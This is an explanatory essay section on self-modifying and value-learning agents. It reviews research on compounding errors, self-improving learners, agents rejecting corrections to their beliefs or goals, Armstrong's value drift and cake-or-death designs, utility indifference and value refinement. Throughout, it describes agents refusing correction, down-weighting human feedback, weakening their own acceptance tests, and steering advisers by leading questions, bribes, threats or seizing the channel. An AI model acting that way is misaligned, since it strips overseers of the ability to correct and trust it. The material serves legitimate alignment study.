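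Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to agents that are part of the world they reason about. No ordinary program can be such an oracle, but a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. The agents have unlimited computing power, so they have little reason to want a faster successor. Wyeth and Hutter's main reservation is that unlimited computing power makes it unclear how the agents would treat repeated self-improvement.

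### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and his co-authors proved in Theorem 16 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model to study agents that make mistakes. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the most total discounted utility any agent can get is again 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

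They distinguish four kinds of error: an agent may choose options slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs, or discount the future too heavily. The table gives the most an agent could lose from a given step onwards because of each of the first three errors when γ is 0.9.

| Error | Size of error | Greatest loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | Total value up to 0.1 below the best | 0.1 at step 1, 0.82 at step 21, 10 from step 45 |
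| Wrong utility function | Up to 0.01 at each step | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | Probabilities off by up to 0.01 at each step | 1.65 at any step |

Only the loss from imperfect choices grows over time. If ε is the size of the error, the greatest loss at step t is ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The loss can grow because the agent discounts future losses when it chooses its successors. A loss of δ at step t reduces the value at step 1 by only γ^(t−1) × δ, so the agent may accept it if that reduction is no more than ε.

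For example, a machine could adopt a series of successors that work perfectly for 44 days and then do nothing for the rest of time. Evaluated at the start, this plan falls short of the best plan by 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error of 0.1. On day 45, the machine loses everything it could still have achieved. A machine that couldn't modify itself and whose choices always stayed within 0.1 of the best would never do this, because on day 45 it would choose again with its original competence.

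Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With the same error of 0.1, the loss can become total by step 6 if γ is 0.5, but not until about step 690 if γ is 0.99.

The failure can also depend on a rare event. In a variant of another example, the machine has a 1% chance of seeing a red light on the first day, and it adopts a successor that will stop working if that happens. The successor would then lose 9, but the expected loss is only 0.09. A perfectly rational agent would have a slightly better option, so it would refuse this successor.

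The other errors, small mistakes in the agent's utility function or beliefs, don't grow, because the agent still optimises perfectly given them. It never accepts a successor that it expects to do worse, so its later choices are no further from the truth than its first. The loss is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself.

A loss can be large even if it doesn't grow. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99, which makes the maximum total value 100, but the machine uses 0.9. It then gives the first seven days slightly more weight than all later days combined, so it would choose seven perfect days followed by nothing over seven wasted days followed by perfect days forever. Under the right discount factor, its choice is worth about 7 and the alternative about 93.

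Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and that most agents with such errors may do better. Whether the decline matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really cared that little about later days, they would lose only 0.097 from the successors that stop on day 45. But designers may use discounting only to make planning easier, and those who do would regret the result. Telling the agent that it makes mistakes might not help, because the same error would affect its reasoning about them.

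### Better results now, less ability to learn

An agent can also damage the process it uses to discover its own mistakes. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a learner that changes itself whenever it can prove from its limited evidence that the change will immediately raise its utility. They identify a "utility-learning tension" between raising utility in this way and remaining able to learn.

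In the main example, the learner classifies cases by the sign of a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases the learner's utility. Suppose the paperclip machine has tested wire at 20 different temperatures and wants to predict at which temperatures it will snap. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to these tests. By degree 19, the machine can fit any results at those 20 temperatures, even pure noise, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the next test correctly.

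The capacity of a family of rules that sort cases into two groups is the largest number of cases the family can sort in every possible way. Polynomials of degree 19, for example, have a capacity of 20. Some learners are guaranteed to find a nearly optimal rule with high probability from some fixed number of examples, wherever the examples come from. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together.

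Limiting capacity at each step isn't enough. A machine that holds only one rule at a time has zero capacity at each step, but if it can replace that rule with any other, the set of rules it can reach has unlimited capacity.

A learner can also have too little memory. Wang and colleagues show that a learner with a fixed number of memory states can't reliably learn a simple cut-off, such as "every number from k upwards", when k can be any whole number, though a learner with unlimited memory can. So if the paperclip machine freed some memory to make an eleventh paperclip, it might later be unable to learn something that would have let it make many more.

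The theorem doesn't imply that learners will usually destroy their own ability to learn. To prove that some would keep raising their capacity forever, Wang and colleagues assume a utility function that rewards capacity for its own sake. Without this bonus, a learner might stop at a low capacity because it expected no gain from raising it. A learner that loses the guarantee may also still learn well, and they acknowledge that modern machine learning often succeeds far beyond what such guarantees predict. Their results also assume that all the data come independently from one unchanging source.

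The conflict depends partly on the learner's short-sightedness. A Gödel machine adds up its rewards until the end of its life, so it would reject a change that it knew would ruin its later predictions. But this is hard to know, because a machine that has fitted its past data too closely will also tend to overestimate how well it will do in future.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. First, it must reduce the error measured on separate test data by more than 2e + τ, where e is the most that the measured error is likely to differ from the true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth making. The factor of two covers the case where the measured error is too high for the old rule and too low for the new one. Second, the new rule must belong to a family of rules whose capacity the designers limited before seeing the test data.

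With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, so the learner eventually has to stop. If the learner starts with an error of 30%, the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the learner can make at most 10 changes.

But a learner that can modify itself may gain by weakening these tests. The guarantee therefore holds only if the tests are fixed, enforced from outside, or protected by a further test that any change to them must pass. Wang and colleagues describe this as a regress, in which whatever protects the tests also needs protection, and don't claim to have solved it.

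### Seeming optimal and being optimal

Like the machine that wrongly believed a better prediction module was broken, an agent with false beliefs can be in equilibrium even though a change would make it better off. (An agent can also settle on mistaken values, which is a different kind of false convergence.)

Suppose the paperclip machine buys wire from supplier A and makes 10 paperclips a day. It is 99% sure that supplier B's wire is brittle and would yield only 2 a day, and gives a 1% chance that the wire is sound and would yield 15. The wire is in fact sound. An engineer offers to correct the machine's belief directly, after which it would buy from B. Under its current beliefs, the machine expects that switching would yield 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 15 = 2.13 paperclips a day, so it refuses. The machine is in equilibrium, although accepting the correction would have raised its output by half. As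 long as it buys only from A, it will get no evidence that it is wrong.

The machine might still try B's wire for a day. It would lose 8 paperclips if the wire is brittle, but gain 5 on every remaining day if the wire is sound. With a 1% chance that the wire is sound, the trial is worthwhile only if the machine has at least 159 days left.

The engineer could also tell the machine that the wire is sound. If the machine thinks the engineer is right about such things 90% of the time, it will raise its probability for this to about 8%. It will still refuse to have its belief rewritten, but the trial is now worthwhile with only 18 days left. So an agent can reject a correction offered as a self-modification and still reach the same belief through evidence.

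That route depends on how the machine responds to what people tell it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its update rule to give the corrections almost no weight. It keeps improving at its task, so it still looks competent, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. If the paperclip machine had done this, the engineer's statement would leave the chance at about 1%, and with 100 days left the machine would no longer run the trial.

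Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent's estimate of every policy's value is within ε of the true value, the policy it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because it might overvalue the first by ε and undervalue the second by ε. But the paperclip machine's estimate for supplier B is too low by almost 13 paperclips a day, so the bound is far too loose to rule out a loss of 5. Requiring proof wouldn't help either, because a Gödel machine whose axioms included the same false belief about the wire could correctly deduce that the engineer's correction would reduce its expected output.

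Something similar happens in existing AI systems that edit their own instructions and tools. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, report that the scores such systems use to accept changes can rise while the systems become less correct by outside standards. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave a system tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, and the system added a standing instruction to skip the usual certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Presumably skipping the check didn't lower their scores on the clean tasks, so, like the paperclip machine with supplier B, they had no reason to reconsider it.

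## Agents with opposite values, and an agent still learning its own

The paperclip machine that distrusted supplier B had a false belief, and testing the wire for a day would have exposed it. An agent with bad values can't discover that they are bad this way, because it judges the results of every test by those same values.

The usual example is Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. According to the LessWrong entry *preference stability*, he expects that he would then commit murders, which he now regards as bad. He might be delighted with the murders after taking the pill, but he decides whether to take it using his present values.

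In the same way, the paperclip machine would refuse an engineer's offer to replace its utility function with one that counts the people it helps.

| What the machine values | Paperclips it makes | People it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 | 0 |
| Helping people | 2 | 8 |

The machine values paperclips, so it compares 10 with 2 and refuses. If it had valued people instead, it would have compared 8 with 0 and refused an offer from the engineer to make it value paperclips. Either way, the machine is in equilibrium by the corrected definition, so being in equilibrium is no reason to think that one set of values is better than the other.

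The forum post *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* contrasts Gandhi with someone who has hay fever. This person cares about pollen because they have to avoid it to think without sneezing, but would happily take a drug that let them stop caring. The post raises the question of whether our willingness to change how we feel about something is a good guide to whether it matters morally. That willingness is a better guide to whether we want the thing for its own sake. The hay fever sufferer only wanted to stop sneezing, so the drug doesn't change their basic values. The paperclip machine would refuse to stop caring about paperclips as firmly as Gandhi refuses the pill, but its refusal doesn't make paperclips morally important.

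### Flaws that don't correct themselves

On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls a property like this a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom". The property can take several forms, and an agent with any one of them will, other things being equal, only turn itself into agents that share it. The main example is the utility function, which he calls a "Humean" degree of freedom, presumably after David Hume, who held that reason alone can't tell us what to want.

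The paperclip machine has a reason to fix most of its other flaws. If it is bad at physics or poker, or crashes when it sees certain pictures, it will probably make fewer paperclips. A machine with almost any other goal would also have a reason to fix these flaws. But wanting paperclips instead of human flourishing doesn't reduce the number of paperclips, so a designer can't expect the machine to fix this flaw as it becomes more capable.

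The machine also won't acquire the missing values by learning more about the world. Suppose someone asks it to cure cancer without bad side effects. It could learn every effect of every drug and still not know which effects were bad, because that depends on what the person values. It could also learn what the person values, but it would still need a reason to act on that knowledge.

An agent's initial probabilities can also be a degree of freedom of this kind. Suppose a stranger asks the machine for one paperclip and promises 10^100 paperclips in return. If the machine gives such promises a 10^-50 chance of being kept, it expects to gain about 10^50 paperclips by handing one over. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. An engineer might regard the machine's response as a bug and offer to make it ignore such strangers. But by its current probabilities, the machine would lose 10^50 expected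 paperclips if it accepted the repair.

A commenter on the Arbital entry wrote that designers could get these properties right either by working out the correct settings and building them in, or by building a system that defers to human judgment, including the judgments people would reach on reflection. The commenter preferred deference, since designers will probably need it for values anyway. Another commenter replied that deference may only move the problem, because a system that models people who have never heard of Pascal's mugging might learn a simple rule that fits everything they approve of, and then apply that rule to the mugger's promise.

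### Errors that remove the objections to them

If agents with bad values can be in equilibrium too, a process that aims at equilibrium may stop at bad values. Armstrong argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that errors make this likely. Someone who follows Rawls's method stops when they are satisfied with their moral outlook. They hope their original intuitions have led them to a good one, but they don't use those intuitions to decide when to stop.

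Armstrong's example is someone trying to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom. The two are hard to balance, and dropping one makes the task much easier. If the person drops freedom, they no longer hold the value that would make them object to its loss, so they are unlikely to take it up again.

Suppose each time this person revises their outlook, they have a 2% chance of dropping one of the values by mistake. The chance that they still have both after 50 revisions is 0.98^50, or about 36%. These errors accumulate in one direction because a person who has lost a value has a simpler outlook with less to revise, and so is less likely to recover the value than they were to lose it.

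The corrected definition protects against some of this. A person who still holds both values and foresees the effects of dropping freedom will judge those effects by both values, and will usually refuse. They can lose the value only by misjudging the effects or by changing accidentally. Once they have lost it, the corrected definition preserves the loss, because they now judge any proposal to restore the value without caring about freedom. Yudkowsky's earlier worry that an AI's values might drift and then freeze has the same structure.

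*Reflective Equilibrium* describes a similar objection to Rawls's rule that people should start only from judgments they are confident about. Someone with far-right commitments may still feel some pull towards equality and liberty. If that pull is too weak to count as a confident judgment, the rule excludes it, even though it might have corrected their other judgments.

How much Armstrong's objection matters depends partly on what people mean by equilibrium. According to *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* on LessWrong, philosophers usually mean a temporary agreement among a person's judgments, which new considerations may upset. Yudkowsky and others mean a final, stable one, such as a person might reach after considering every possible moral argument. Someone who expects to revise their outlook again will be more suspicious of any equilibrium they reach. Even so, a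 person who has stopped valuing freedom will give it no weight when they judge new considerations.

Armstrong lists several kinds of remedy: preventing errors, specifying most of the values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognise bad stopping points. For instance, because dropping a value makes an outlook simpler, designers could require the final values to be about as complex as human ones. But a commenter pointed out that some simplifications are improvements, such as when a person stops applying different moral rules to people of different races.

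Another commenter suggested running several copies of the process and comparing them. Armstrong answered that groups converge too, and that we shouldn't expect agreement among AIs to be informative in the way agreement among people is. Comparing copies would reveal an accidental loss in one of them, but not a mistake they all made.

In the most direct reply, a commenter called equilibrium a necessary condition and denied that anyone had proposed it as the aim. The commenter said many ways of setting up an agent's goals don't even meet this condition, and added that designers who want a stable set of values don't have to find it by repeated revision.

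A simple calculation illustrates both the objection and the reply. Squaring leaves two numbers unchanged, 0 and 1. If you start at exactly 1 and keep squaring, you stay there, but if you start at 0.99, ten squarings take you below 0.0001. A small error at the start therefore leads you toward 0 instead of 1, and further squaring won't bring you back. Solving x = x² finds both numbers without repeated squaring, but it doesn't tell you which one you should want.

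On this reply, equilibrium still works as a filter, although bad values can pass it. A further commenter questioned even the filter, because humans are the only adequately friendly intelligent systems we know of, and we don't pass it. Another commenter answered that an AI could change itself far more effectively than we can. The objector then suggested that an AI might be able to modify itself extensively while remaining uncertain about some question of value. The other commenter agreed this was possible but thought such an AI seemed very unstable.

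### Cake or death

An agent that is unsure what is good can still be stable. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives an example adapted from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It is 50% sure that cakes are good and 50% sure that deaths are good. Before it acts, it can ask for advice, and the answer will settle the question for it.

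Whether the agent asks depends on the kind of uncertainty it has. Suppose first that its current utility function gives half a point for each cake and half a point for each death, and that the answer will replace this function. If the answer is "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 0.5 by the current function. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Without asking, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

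Armstrong treats this as a design error. The agent applies the corrected definition correctly, but to a utility function that doesn't represent uncertainty. The function gives cakes and deaths half weight each. Asking would turn the agent into one that wants only one of them, so it has as much reason to refuse as Gandhi does.

Now suppose the agent has a fixed higher-level function that counts cakes if cakes are good and deaths if deaths are good. If it asks, it will make one good cake half the time and cause three good deaths the other half, for an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which have a 50% chance of being good, for an average of 1.5, so it asks. Like the AI whose goal depended on a mathematical conjecture, it learns what to pursue without changing its utility function, so the corrected definition doesn't forbid asking.

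But a fixed function isn't enough to make the agent learn honestly. Suppose the higher-level function counts cakes if the answer is "cake" and deaths if the answer is "death", and gives each half weight if the agent never asks. If the agent knows the answer will be "cake", asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear the answer it wants.

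The difference is clearer if the agent can choose its adviser. Suppose a pastry chef answers "cake" every time if cakes are good, and 60% of the time if deaths are good. An undertaker is equally biased towards "death". Overall, each gives their favourite answer 80% of the time. A third adviser is always right. The table gives the value of each choice when the agent can make one cake or three deaths.

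| Adviser | The answer replaces a half-and-half function | The answer makes something good | The answer is evidence of what is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pastry chef | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Undertaker | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Reliable adviser | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent with the half-and-half function doesn't ask anyone. If the answer makes something good, the agent asks the undertaker, because the undertaker will probably approve of whatever is easiest for the agent to do. If the answer is only evidence of what is good, the agent asks the reliable adviser. It doesn't ask the pastry chef, because hearing "cake" from the chef would raise its probability that cakes are good to only 62.5%, and it would still cause the three deaths.

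Armstrong describes subtler ways to steer an answer. An agent could question people when they were tired, or ask leading questions. It could also exploit the fact that many people who would pull a lever to divert a runaway train, killing one person to save others, would not push someone in front of it. In extreme cases, it might bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and answer its own questions.

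### When the agent has no reason to steer the answer

Let V₀(x) be the value the agent now assigns to an outcome x, and let V₁(x) be the value it assigns after acting and hearing any answer. If the agent judges outcomes by its later values, it expects x to be worth E[V₁(x) | a] after taking action a.

Suppose actions a and b both lead to x and differ only in how they affect the agent's values. It has no reason to choose between them if E[V₁(x) | a] = E[V₁(x) | b]. One thing it can do is avoid the question, which leaves its valuation at V₀(x). So for every outcome x and every action a, we need

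E[V₁(x) | a] = V₀(x).

The agent's expected future valuation must equal its present one, whatever it does. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". In the example, no action can change the average weight the agent expects to give cakes. The agent can still change its mind completely, since an answer may move the weight from 50% to 0% or 100%, as long as it considers those two results equally likely.

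When the undertaker's answer makes something good, the condition fails. The agent now gives deaths a weight of 50%, but expects to give them 80% on average after asking. When the answer is only evidence about what is good, the condition holds by the rules of probability. The undertaker says "death" 80% of the time, which raises the probability that deaths are good to 62.5%, and says "cake" 20% of the time, which lowers it to zero. The average is still 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The agent can't control what the evidence will support by choosing which evidence to get.

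An agent can meet this condition and still avoid learning its own values. Suppose it gives cakes and deaths a weight of 50% each. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. Without advice, it will make three of the easy one, worth 1.5. But it knows that a reliable adviser would say that the good one is the hard one. If it asks, it will make one good thing, worth 1, so it avoids the adviser. The condition still holds because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the hard one, which keeps the average weight on each at 50%.

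To close this gap, Armstrong requires the same equality given any other fact h:

E[P(u is right | h, a)] = P(u is right | h),

for every candidate utility function u and every action a. Let h be the fact that deaths are easy. An agent that knows what the adviser would say must then already give deaths no weight if h is true. It will bake a single cake whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

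An agent that meets this condition and judges its future actions by its future values will ask about values only to make better decisions. If it had no influence on the world, it wouldn't care whether it learned them. Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent and thought the condition might be too strong. Designers might also want an agent that is eager to learn its values early on, but such an agent would have a reason to avoid people who might make it less certain of them.

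### Paying the agent to change

Armstrong's paper also offers a cruder design, in which the agent does replace its function but receives compensation. The agent maximises u until a signal tells it to maximise v. It then adopts

v − E[v | the switch happens] + E[u | the switch fails].

The design assumes that the signal always has a tiny chance of failing, so that the agent can calculate the last term. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make 10 paperclips if the signal fails and to help 8 people if it gets through. Its new function is the number of people it helps, minus 8, plus 10. It expects a score of 10 either way, so it has no reason to block or send the signal.

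Like the hedonistic chess player, this agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. Adding constants made the naive definition useless, but here the designer has chosen a constant that cancels every gain from changing the function, so the agent has no incentive to tamper. Judged by paperclips alone, the switch would still be a loss of eight.

Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on u before the switch and purely on v afterwards, which has odd results. Suppose the signal that triggers the switch will arrive tonight, and the agent can make 10 paperclips today or 12 tomorrow. It acts as if the switch will fail, so it waits, but tomorrow it no longer wants to make any. It would also use up a hospital's supplies today for one extra paperclip, although tomorrow it will want to help the patients. It has no reason to preserve the machinery that receives the signal, or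 to include that machinery in other agents it builds.

### Learning what an option contains

The cake-or-death agent begins with two complete utility functions and doesn't know which is right. But people are often uncertain because they haven't thought through what an option involves. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first they see only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. There are several ways to divide the orange, and one of them gives both people what they care about most.

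London and Mohseni call this value refinement. The agent takes an act A and distinguishes two ways of doing it, B₁ and B₂. Before reflecting, it doesn't know what utilities u₁ and u₂ it will give them, or what probability q it will give to B₁ if it does A. Their refinement reflection principle requires that

U₀(A) = E[q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂].

Applied to a single option, the expected-valuation condition requires the agent's present valuation of an act to equal the valuation it expects to have after thinking more carefully. If the arborist expected reflection to make dividing the orange look better on average, the arborist should already value dividing it more. Gandhi's pill fails the test because he knows it would make him value murders more highly than he does now.

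The main theorem concerns an agent that obeys the principle and refines the option it currently ranks highest. Both versions of the act must have nonzero probability, and there must be some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ. If refining does not itself lower the agent's utility, the expected value of its best option afterwards is strictly higher than the value of its best option now.

Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5 and fighting at 3. There are two equally likely ways of dividing it. There is a 50% chance that reflection will show that both are worth 5, and a 50% chance that it will show that one is worth 8 and the other 2. The average is 5 in either case, as the principle requires. But the arborist can choose the better way after reflecting, so reflecting first is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5.

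The proof uses the same fact. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is strictly greater if they differ and both have some weight. The gain therefore comes from having a finer choice, so the arborist gains only if able to choose how to divide the orange. Refining a worse option might not help the arborist. For example, distinguishing between the two ways of fighting would be pointless if neither could be worth more than 4.

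London and Mohseni conclude that an agent should treat its utility function as provisional and refine it before maximising it. This need not conflict with the idea that agents should protect their utility functions, because they distinguish refinement from changes that transform an agent's preferences. Refinement specifies more precisely what the agent is already committed to. In their model, an ideal agent has considered every distinction, and an ordinary agent starts with only the coarser part of the ideal agent's utilities. In this respect, the ordinary agent resembles the cake-or-death agent that treats the answer as evidence.

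They also prove that when two people bargain over something with two parts, both expect to gain by refining it if they might turn out to value the parts differently. The expected gain is largest when their priorities are exactly opposite. If the arborist cares only about the seeds and the baker only about the rind, each can get all of what they want instead of half. Another theorem covers games that look like pure conflict, but it doesn't apply to chess, where the players know that one side's gain will always be the other's loss.

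Refinement can also resolve some conflicts between a single agent's values without requiring the agent to decide how much each value matters. Suppose someone values honesty and compassion and has to choose between telling the truth and lying.

| Act | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 2 | 6 |
| Tell the truth | 9 | 4 |
| Tell it bluntly | 9 | 1 |
| Tell it gently | 9 | 7 |

Before refining, this person has to give up some of one value for the other. Afterwards, they can tell the truth gently, which serves both values better than lying does. London and Mohseni prove that this has some chance of happening whenever the agent's uncertainty allows for it, but not that the chance is high. Refining is a better solution than the one in Armstrong's example, where a person torn between preserving cultures and protecting freedom drops one of them.

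If each refinement brings a loss as well as a gain, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain is at least as large as the loss. This assumes that the gains shrink towards zero. If successive refinements gain 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and each loses 0.5, the agent should do two of them, for a net gain of 1.3. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggested that an agent stop improving its morality when further improvement would lose more than it gained, and start again if it turned out to have more time.

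These rules give the agent a reason to stop other than approving of itself, but it still has to use its current values to estimate the gains from further thought. A person who no longer values individual freedom may see no important difference between a culture that people are free to leave and one that they are not. They will then expect to gain nothing by thinking about it further, so they will stop.
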